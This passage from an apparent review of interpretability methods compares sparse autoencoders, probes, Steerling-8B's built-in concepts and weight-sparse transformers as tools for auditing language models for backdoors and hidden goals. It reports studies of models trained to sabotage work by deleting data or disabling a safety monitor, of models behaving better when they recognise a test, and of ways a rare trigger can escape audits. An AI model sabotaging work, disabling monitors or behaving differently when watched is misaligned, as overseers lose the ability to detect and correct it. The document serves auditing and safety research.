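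Newer tools that answer in sentences are easier to use than a list of latents, but they also have weaknesses. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether such tools could reveal that a hint had misled a model or that the model had made something up. Using activations from several layers and token positions improved the results. Performance rose early in training on every test, but longer training made it worse on some of the auditing tests. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes how oracles trained on a particular model's activations can develop blind spots for particular concepts, so a model may still represent deception even if the oracle doesn't mention it.

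### Monitoring for a known problem

When a developer knows what to look for and has labelled examples, it is hard to find a better method than a linear probe. The probes for the date-triggered backdoor are one example. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared probes with SAEs at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the ordinary activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt that were not in its training data. Classifiers that used SAE latents were noticeably worse on those new kinds of prompt.

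*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE-based probes under conditions that might favour them: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. The probes outperformed ordinary methods on some datasets but had no consistent advantage. This makes sense because an SAE-based classifier can use only what its latents capture, while a linear probe can use any direction in the activation.

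*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that these negative results don't count against SAEs as tools for discovery. That is sound, since probes need a concept chosen in advance and SAEs don't. But Sheshadri and colleagues compared SAEs with prompting techniques, which don't need one either.

Steerling-8B comes with detectors for its 33,732 named concepts. These detectors work much like linear probes trained together with the model. Developers don't have to collect labels and train a probe for a named concept, but they do for any other concept, as with an ordinary model.

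A useful monitor also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million messages are harmful, and a detector catches 95 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. That adds 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. Steerling's AUC of 96.2% for detecting its known concepts doesn't show how well it would perform at this task. Testing that would require comparing its detectors with ordinary probes on the same messages, at the same rate of false alarms.

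### Guide Labs' audit of Steerling

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) presents a two-stage audit of the company's own model. In the first stage, a user looks at a harmful output, identifies the concepts that contributed to it and retrieves similar passages from the training data. In the second, the user can suppress those concepts, or take the pattern of concept activations behind a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", and impose it on the model when it answers a harmful prompt.

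The company tested this on prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that includes requests about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The share of prompts that led to a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. The post doesn't include the number of prompts tested. If there were 100, the 95% confidence interval for the 29% figure would be about 20% to 38%. The improvement would still be clear, but the estimate would be too imprecise for close comparisons with other methods.

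Guide Labs also reports that the edits did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. However, the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model of similar size, not Steerling, so the two models may have differed in how often they gave harmful answers before the edits or fine-tuning. The comparison also left out the easiest alternative, a prompt telling Steerling to refuse such requests.

A model that refused everything would score 0% on this test, so the result is hard to interpret without the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which the post doesn't report. This matters most for the imposed refusal, which could block a chemistry student's harmless question as well as a bomb-maker's. Deciding when to apply it also requires a separate detector for harmful prompts.

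The post is also unclear about which edit produced the improvement. The text attributes it to suppression and imposed refusals combined, while a caption seems to attribute it to each separately. If the improvement came mainly from imposed refusals, the first stage contributed little, because copying a refusal doesn't require knowing which concepts caused the harmful answer.

The test is therefore evidence about whether the built-in concepts can control a model's behaviour, but not about whether they help auditors discover problems. The answers were obviously harmful, and a base model with no safety training would be expected to give them. Researchers can also steer ordinary models towards refusing along a single direction, so a fair test of the built-in concepts would include that edit for comparison.

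### Where did the output come from?

The post says that Steerling can trace an output to the training documents that "shaped it", but Madsen and colleagues claim only that it finds similar text. The search works as follows:

1. Split the output into short passages and run each one through Steerling.
2. Average the activations over the tokens of a passage, which gives one vector.
3. Use a small trained network to convert this vector into the format of an index of about 11 billion training passages.
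4. Return the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it.

The conversion in step 3 is necessary because a different model produced the vectors in the index. Madsen and colleagues say that such a search is meaningful if its similarity scores reflect Steerling's own representations, and that this is guaranteed when the same model encodes both the query and the index. Their system uses two models, so its results partly reflect the other model's representations.

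Even a perfect measure of similarity wouldn't show which training text caused an output. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 nearly identical guides to making smoke bombs. The search may return one of them with a very high score, but removing that guide and retraining would probably not change the output. The retrieved text can also be about a different subject. In one of Guide Labs' own examples, the output states that Barack Obama was the 44th US president, and the search returns an article about Abraham Lincoln.

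Such a search can still save an auditor time. If a model keeps praising a particular company, searching the training data for similar passages might turn up advertisements that someone forgot to filter out. The auditor could then test whether the advertisements caused the praise by training small models with and without them. But the concept module isn't essential for this. A developer could build the same kind of index for an ordinary model, and Anthropic's investigator already had a search tool for the training data in the auditing game.

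### Could a list of concepts reveal a hidden goal?

A fixed list of concepts can provide a lead if it includes the subject of the hidden goal. For the model that opposed AI regulation, a named concept for AI policy might have given the investigator the same lead as the SAE latents.

However, a text's subject is not enough to show whether it is deceptive. A correct answer, an honest mistake and a lie about a drug's side effects could have identical content labels, because all three are about medicine and side effects. Only eight labels on Steerling's list cover topics relevant to alignment, and even a label for deception might mark text about deception, such as a detective story, instead of deceptive text.

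Better labels could help, but they would be difficult to produce. The Atlas pipeline labels passages from the text alone, but whether a passage is a lie depends on what the writer believed. To label a model's hidden goal, developers would need examples of the model pursuing it, which they would have only if they already knew about the goal.

This leaves the concepts without labels. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them after training by listing the tokens each vector promotes most. The company found concepts for British spelling, typing errors, broken text encoding and the word "you" in six languages. Nobody had specified these concepts in advance, so the unknown part of the module can reveal something its developers did not list.

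These examples are easy to recognise because each has typical tokens. A concept meaning "this user can't check my answer" might affect many word choices without strongly promoting any one word. An auditor who looked only at its top tokens would probably dismiss it as noise.

Guide Labs measured the coherence of the unknown concepts using the model's own vectors. Most scored about 0.20–0.30, compared with 0.35–0.45 for the named concepts, though a language model rated the two groups as similarly clear and useful. In its post, Guide Labs compares the concepts with random neuron directions from other models, which are an easy baseline, but not with SAE latents. The results therefore can't show that the concepts would give an auditor better leads than SAE latents would.

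The residual term could hide a problem completely. If a backdoor affected one token in 10,000 and worked entirely through the residual, Steerling's average concept contribution score would fall by less than 0.0001. An auditor could learn more by looking for cases where removing the residual changes the output token. Many of these would be harmless, such as unusual names or formatting, but they would show where the concepts didn't account for the output.

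A hidden goal could also affect an answer in the transformer layers, before the concept module. If those layers made answers worse for certain users, the module might correctly identify an answer as being about medicine without showing why it was worse.

Researchers could test this with an auditing game. One team would train versions of Steerling with hidden behaviours, some on subjects the concept list covers and some on subjects it doesn't. Other teams would have the same amount of time to investigate using prompts, the built-in concepts or an SAE. The results of Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual method, adding behaviours after ordinary training, may make them unrealistically easy to find, so the first team could also try mixing them into ordinary training.

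### Claiming that a problem is absent

A search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as its chance of finding something. Suppose an auditor believes there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden problem. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the remaining chance depends on how many problems it normally catches:

| Share of problems the audit catches | Chance of a problem after a clean audit |
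|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The first two rows use figures from Sheshadri and colleagues: the average success rate on their hardest models and the best tool's success rate across all 56 models. Even the best tool would reduce the chance by only about half. A real audit could also face a kind of problem that nobody has planted in a test, and the detection rate for that kind would be unknown.

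Developers' published audits rely heavily on observing how models behave. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic built an AI agent that held hundreds of conversations with the model to provoke worrying behaviour, and described the agent's findings in the release assessment. In tests on models with planted behaviours, the agent found 7 of 10, but a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced.

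In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of this process on five models at Anthropic. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor, and two had not. An automated agent produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 different instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and correctly classified all five models.

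The automated agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and even explicit statements of intent, but the overall summary and average scores didn't show this. The auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. A coverage score averaged over millions of tokens can hide a rare problem in the same way.

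The saboteurs in the test also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues therefore claim only that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. If a model misbehaved in 1 of every 1,000 independent conversations, an audit of 2,100 conversations would miss it about 12% of the time. If it misbehaved only in situations that the audit never created, more conversations of the same kind wouldn't help.

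Interpretability could help with this last problem if it showed that the mechanism for a behaviour was missing, not just inactive. That would require nearly complete coverage, which neither Steerling nor an SAE provides. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers come closer, because researchers can in principle inspect every connection, but so far they have done so only for simple tasks.

A more modest use is to make behavioural tests more reliable, since a model might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed internal representations linked to recognising a test. Misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests, so the unedited results had made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Guide Labs could try the same edit on Steerling if Steerling's concept list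 includes a suitable concept. It would first have to check that the concept is active when Steerling itself is being tested, and not only when it processes text about exams.

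## What does each approach cost, and can an existing model be converted?

A post-hoc method leaves the model as capable as it was, but later requires compute to run the tools and people's time to read their output. Building interpretability into a model makes training more expensive and may make the model less capable. Weight-sparse transformers are also more expensive to run.

### The bill for explaining a finished model

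An SAE has an encoder column and a decoder row for every latent, so with m latents and activations of d numbers it has about 2 × m × d weights. The SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B had about 131,000 latents, and the model's residual stream has 4,096 numbers. Each SAE therefore has about 1.07 billion weights and covers one place in the model. SAEs for all 32 layers would have about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model itself.

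Cross-layer transcoders are larger than ordinary transcoders because each latent has a decoder vector for its own layer and every later layer. In Anthropic's 18-layer research model, that averages 9.5 vectors per latent if every layer has the same number of latents. Ten million latents would then have about 95 million decoder vectors, compared with 10 million in ordinary transcoders.

Training these tools also requires recording activations on a huge amount of text. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that Gemma Scope took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and that it saved about 20 pebibytes (more than 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Because the suite is public, other researchers can use it without repeating that work.

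Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions can also greatly reduce the model's ability. OpenAI reported in 2024 that when it passed GPT-4's activations through an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. This loss indicates how much of the model's ability the SAE fails to capture. It doesn't affect users, because they run the original model.

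Each round of fine-tuning adds work. It changes the model's activations, so an older dictionary may reconstruct them less well, and anything new the model learns may end up in the error term. Retraining the dictionary isn't always necessary, since OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent by comparing latents before and after fine-tuning. But researchers still have to measure the error again and repeat their interventions on the new weights. Fine-tuning a model with built-in concepts also takes extra work. Before tuning Steerling-8B to follow instructions, Guide Labs labelled the entire instruction dataset with concepts, and the known and unknown parts still overlapped more after tuning.

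People's time may be the tightest limit. A successful circuit trace takes a trained user one or two hours, and Lindsey and colleagues succeeded on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed attempts take as long, each useful trace takes four to eight hours and explains one prompt. OpenAI spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits it interpreted in weight-sparse transformers, but each circuit covers every prompt in its task. Steerling calculates its concept contributions as it runs, so most of the work went into the labels.

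### Labelling a training corpus

The main training run for Steerling used 320 A100 GPUs for about 21 days, or 161,000 GPU-hours. Running the labelling model added little compute. That model has about 0.6 billion parameters and needs roughly two operations per parameter to read a token, so reading 1.24 trillion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² used to train Steerling.

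Designing the labels was harder. Madsen and colleagues tried several open models for writing the original tags. Microsoft's Phi models got stuck in repetitive loops, and Qwen2.5-7B often produced output that software couldn't parse. With 44 million passages, a 1% formatting error rate would have ruined 440,000 annotations. They also tried nine numbers of clusters, from 100 to 100,000, before settling on 80,000.

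Another developer could reuse the labels to train a different model on the same text. But the list of concepts was fixed before training, so a user who needs one that isn't on it would have to find a suitable unlabelled concept, train a probe, or pay for more training.

### Does the penalty grow with scale?

To test whether concepts cost more in larger models, Madsen and colleagues trained four families: left-to-right and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. They set four compute budgets per family and trained four to six sizes of model at each budget, giving the smaller models more text. At a fixed budget, a very small model has too little capacity and a very large one sees too little text, so the loss is lowest somewhere in between. They took this lowest loss, L*, at each budget C and fitted

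L* = a × C^α.

A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A second fit used all the models and included a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters P and training tokens D:

loss = floor + A / P^p + B / D^q.

| Family | α (90% interval) | Floor (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
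| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The paper concludes that the module shifts these exponents by a small, fixed offset, so the performance penalty from interpretability doesn't grow with scale. The claim that the penalty doesn't grow is better supported than the claim of a fixed offset. When exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with compute. Going by the fitted values, each 100-fold increase in compute would lower the concept models' loss by about 4.5% relative to ordinary left-to-right models and about 8% relative to ordinary diffusion models, so the penalty would shrink and eventually become an advantage. The fit also can't show that the shift in α is fixed, because fitting a power law assumes a constant exponent.

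Madsen and colleagues name a confound that probably explains much of the apparent improvement. Every model has the same list of concepts, which is far too large for the smallest models. Adding the module to a model with 10 million parameters produces a model that is 89% module. By the paper's formula for compute, the module also takes about two thirds of the operations per token, compared with about 3% in Steerling. The smallest concept models therefore perform poorly for the compute they use, which makes the improvement at larger sizes look steeper than it is.

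The experiment also covers a narrower range of compute than the three orders of magnitude the paper reports. The listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, and within either concept family the factor is 31.

Besides loss, the team estimated an exponent for how fast the best model size grows with compute, but this result depends heavily on when they measured it. Adding the module raised the exponent by 0.09 for left-to-right models and 0.05 for diffusion models. For the diffusion models with concepts, the exponent was 0.11 higher when measured after the final stage of training than before it.

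The experiment is still useful evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, since no such penalty appeared over a 31-fold range in either type of model. But it doesn't quantify the penalty in an 8-billion-parameter model or a frontier one.

Developers also have to choose how to split a given budget between model size and training text. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and separating the known part from the unknown part, while more training text did more to improve the match between concept vectors and their names. No single split was best for all four interpretability metrics.

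### Predicting Steerling from smaller models

The fit with a floor predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling, and the simple power law predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The first fit's error of 0.11 nats means that Steerling typically gave the right token about 10% less probability than predicted. This is a respectable forecast, because Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the experiment.

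But the error is in the unfavourable direction and large enough to matter. At an α of −0.072, reducing the loss from 2.72 to 2.61 would take about 1.8 times as much compute, and more if the curve flattens.

The forecast tests whether developers can predict the loss of a large concept model. To measure how the concepts affect loss, they would need to compare it with an ordinary diffusion model of the same size, trained on the same text. Madsen and colleagues don't appear to have trained one, and the fitted curves can't replace it. The curves imply that an ordinary diffusion model's loss can't fall below 2.66 with any amount of compute, which is higher than the 2.61 predicted for Steerling. This is hard to believe, and the interval for that floor, 1.95 to 2.84, includes values well below 2.61.

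### Steerling against other models

Madsen and colleagues compare the base version of Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. They say that it comes within about 10% of the others' average although those models used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The second and third columns below separate out GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems:

| Model | Average of all seven | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
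|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The claim is roughly right, since the six peers average 57.8 and Steerling is 10.8% below that. But it is 23% below OLMo 2, the best of the group. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, and comes last on the other six benchmarks together. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 during mid-training, when the team added more maths and code.

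The gap is wider for the instruction-following version of Steerling, which averages 33.6 on six benchmarks. Five tuned peer models average between 27.9 and 55.4, and Steerling's score is 26% below their mean of 45.4.

None of these gaps isolates the effect of the concepts on performance. Steerling had less compute, which should account for some of the difference. It is also a diffusion model, and only slightly more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in its main run were maths or code. The team also made a mistake that had little to do with interpretability. During the main run, it gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%, a schedule that had done slightly better in a small test. The MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak, probably because the model had too little visible text to learn from. In mid-training, the team returned to uniform masking,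 and the score rose from about 30% to 46%.

A new architecture carries this kind of risk because its developers have fewer tested recipes to follow. The risk should fall if others adopt the design.

### Why sparse weights are so expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If Steerling's main run had needed 100 times as much compute, it would have taken almost six years on the same 320 GPUs. With 1,000 times as much, it would have taken more than 57 years. Their models are much smaller than Steerling, so nobody knows whether the ratio would be the same at Steerling's size.

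The researchers think they can make their models somewhat more efficient. Many neurons stop activating and waste compute, and the training method probably doesn't explore possible connections efficiently. But they expect a large efficiency gap to remain because the nonzero weights can appear anywhere in a matrix. GPUs are fast because they multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and a block that is almost all zeros takes as long as a full one.

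Software that skips zero weights could reduce the compute needed, but it is difficult to use in training because the current method calculates updates and keeps running averages for every weight, including the zeros. Saving most of the compute would require making these calculations sparse too, which could make it harder for training to find good connections.

They therefore don't expect to build a readable frontier model this way, and they suggest two alternatives. The first is to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which would show researchers what to look for in dense models if those learn similar circuits. The second is to connect a sparse model directly to a dense one.

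### Bridges between a sparse model and a dense one

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention and MLP block, a bridge uses an encoder to convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder to convert them back.

Training rewards accurate translation between the dense and sparse models in both directions. It also rewards the sparse model and the bridges when hybrids, which start in one model and switch to the other partway through, match the dense model's predictions. Choosing between the models at L points gives 2^L possible hybrids, so the researchers trained only on those with one switch.

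To test the bridges, they chose an important channel in a sparse circuit, changed it, and translated the change into an edit of the dense model:

edit = strength × (target activation − actual activation) × decoder vector.

Suppose a channel's value is 2 after a double quotation mark and −2 after a single one, and its decoder vector is (0.5, −0.25). Making a double mark look like a single one at full strength changes the channel's value from 2 to −2, a difference of −4, so the edit is −4 × (0.5, −0.25) = (−2, 1).

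The first experiment used a channel of this kind in a four-layer model. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark, and the edit sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing it with a single quotation mark. The second experiment used a channel that was strongly negative on lines of code beginning with words like "if" or "while", which end in a colon. The researchers gave the model a line ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, and moved the channel towards its value for "while True". The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

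Both edits worked in the predicted direction, so the bridges can translate at least some properties into a form that the dense model uses. The edits are weaker evidence that the two models share a circuit, because training had rewarded the models for working with each other's activations, and different circuits can respond to the same input. A difference-of-means vector from the dense model alone might also have changed the quotation mark.

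Bridges also give up the main advantage of sparse training, which is that the sparse transformer is itself the model being explained. When it is used to explain a dense model, it becomes a second network, like a transcoder, and its explanations may be wrong about the dense model. According to the paper, each bridge can be viewed as an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations.

To reduce the cost, Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged model on only a narrow set of tasks, such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. So far this is only a proposal, but the result could support a safety case, which is a developer's argument that a system is safe to use. Refusal seems easier to start with than deception because researchers can collect harmful requests and see which ones the model refuses. Examples of the model deceiving someone would be much harder to collect. A circuit learned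 from narrow data could miss a mechanism that appears only in other situations.

### Adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder

An SAE can also have some of the properties of a concept bottleneck. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this for CLIP's image encoder, which supplies the visual input to the models steered in the paper.

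They began with an ordinary SAE of 65,536 latents and scored each latent for interpretability and steerability. For interpretability, an automated tool found the concept that best matched the latent and measured how well it fitted. For steerability, they set the latent to a high value, gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it to name what it saw in one word. They then measured how close the answer was to the latent's concept.

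Of the latents, 19% were above average on both scores. Because the cut-off was the average, this figure doesn't show how many latents are useful in absolute terms. About 39% were above average for interpretability and 44% for steerability, so 17% would have been above average on both if the scores were unrelated. The actual figure was barely higher, which fits the weak relationship that Wang and colleagues found in language models.

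The SAE also lacked many concepts that a user might want. It covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 28% of 20,000 common English words. To fix both problems, the researchers:

1. Deleted the latents with the lowest combined scores.
2. Added a small concept bottleneck with a unit for each concept the user had asked for.
3. Trained only the new units, to restore the lost reconstruction accuracy, match their assigned concepts and respond to steering.

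Compared with standard SAEs, interpretability improved by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%, averaged over two versions of LLaVA and the image generator UnCLIP. Some of the gain probably comes from deleting the lowest-scoring latents.

These results are for images and may not carry over to text-only models. Kulkarni and colleagues mention AlignSAE, a similar method for language models that another group developed at about the same time. Either way, the original model's weights don't change, so the method is still post-hoc. It can add a concept without retraining the model, but it can't make the model organise its own computation around that concept.

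### Splitting weights instead of training a new model

Sparse weight decomposition, which Yan and colleagues published in August 2026, is the cheapest of these conversions. To find the sparse matrices A and B that replace a weight matrix W, it records activations h on a small sample of text and minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²,

with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries in A and B.

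This objective prioritizes accuracy in the weights that multiply large activations. Suppose one input to the matrix has an average square of 9 and another has 0.1. Ignoring correlations, an error of 0.2 in a weight on the first adds 0.04 × 9 = 0.36 to the total, while an error of 0.5 in a weight on the second adds only 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. This is efficient for ordinary text but could be a weakness in a safety audit, because a rare trigger may depend on inputs that are small in the sample.

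A second version uses no text and treats all inputs equally, so some of its accuracy generally goes to directions the model rarely uses. However, researchers could split the weights again after every stage of training or fine-tuning without recording new activations, so keeping the tools up to date would take much less work.

Yan and colleagues tested the method on models up to Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They replaced only one MLP matrix at that size, compared with the full replacement they achieved in GPT-2 Small. The method doesn't label the new units, so it saves compute and data more than people's time.

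### Who can use these methods on a frontier model?

All of these conversions need the model's weights or activations. For most leading commercial models, only the developer and anyone it gives access to have these. An outside auditor with an ordinary account can send prompts but can't train an SAE. With open-weight models, anyone with enough computing power can do both.

| Method | What it needs besides the weights | Where researchers have used it |
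|---|---|---|
| SAEs and circuit tracing | Large recordings of activations, and people to interpret the results | Commercial models, by their developers, and many open models |
| Sparse weight decomposition | Little or no text | One matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters |
| Concept bottleneck SAE | A trained SAE and a list of concepts | The image encoder of vision-language models |
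| Bridged sparse model | Enough compute to train a sparse model | Four-layer models |

Only the methods in the first row are ready for a frontier developer to use today, and Anthropic applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. A developer could probably try sparse weight decomposition at little cost, but it would first have to check that errors don't build up when it replaces many matrices.

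Steerling's approach is missing from the table because its developers trained the model from scratch. Another company could follow the same recipe for its next model if it were willing to label its training text and risk some loss of ability. Converting an existing model may take less training. Mid-training used only 11% of Steerling's total tokens, yet it improved the model's response to its concept vectors. Researchers could add a concept module to an ordinary open model and continue training it on a similar amount of labelled text. No published study appears to have tried this with a large language model. Such an experiment would show whether a transformer that has already learned its own representations can reorganise them around named concepts.
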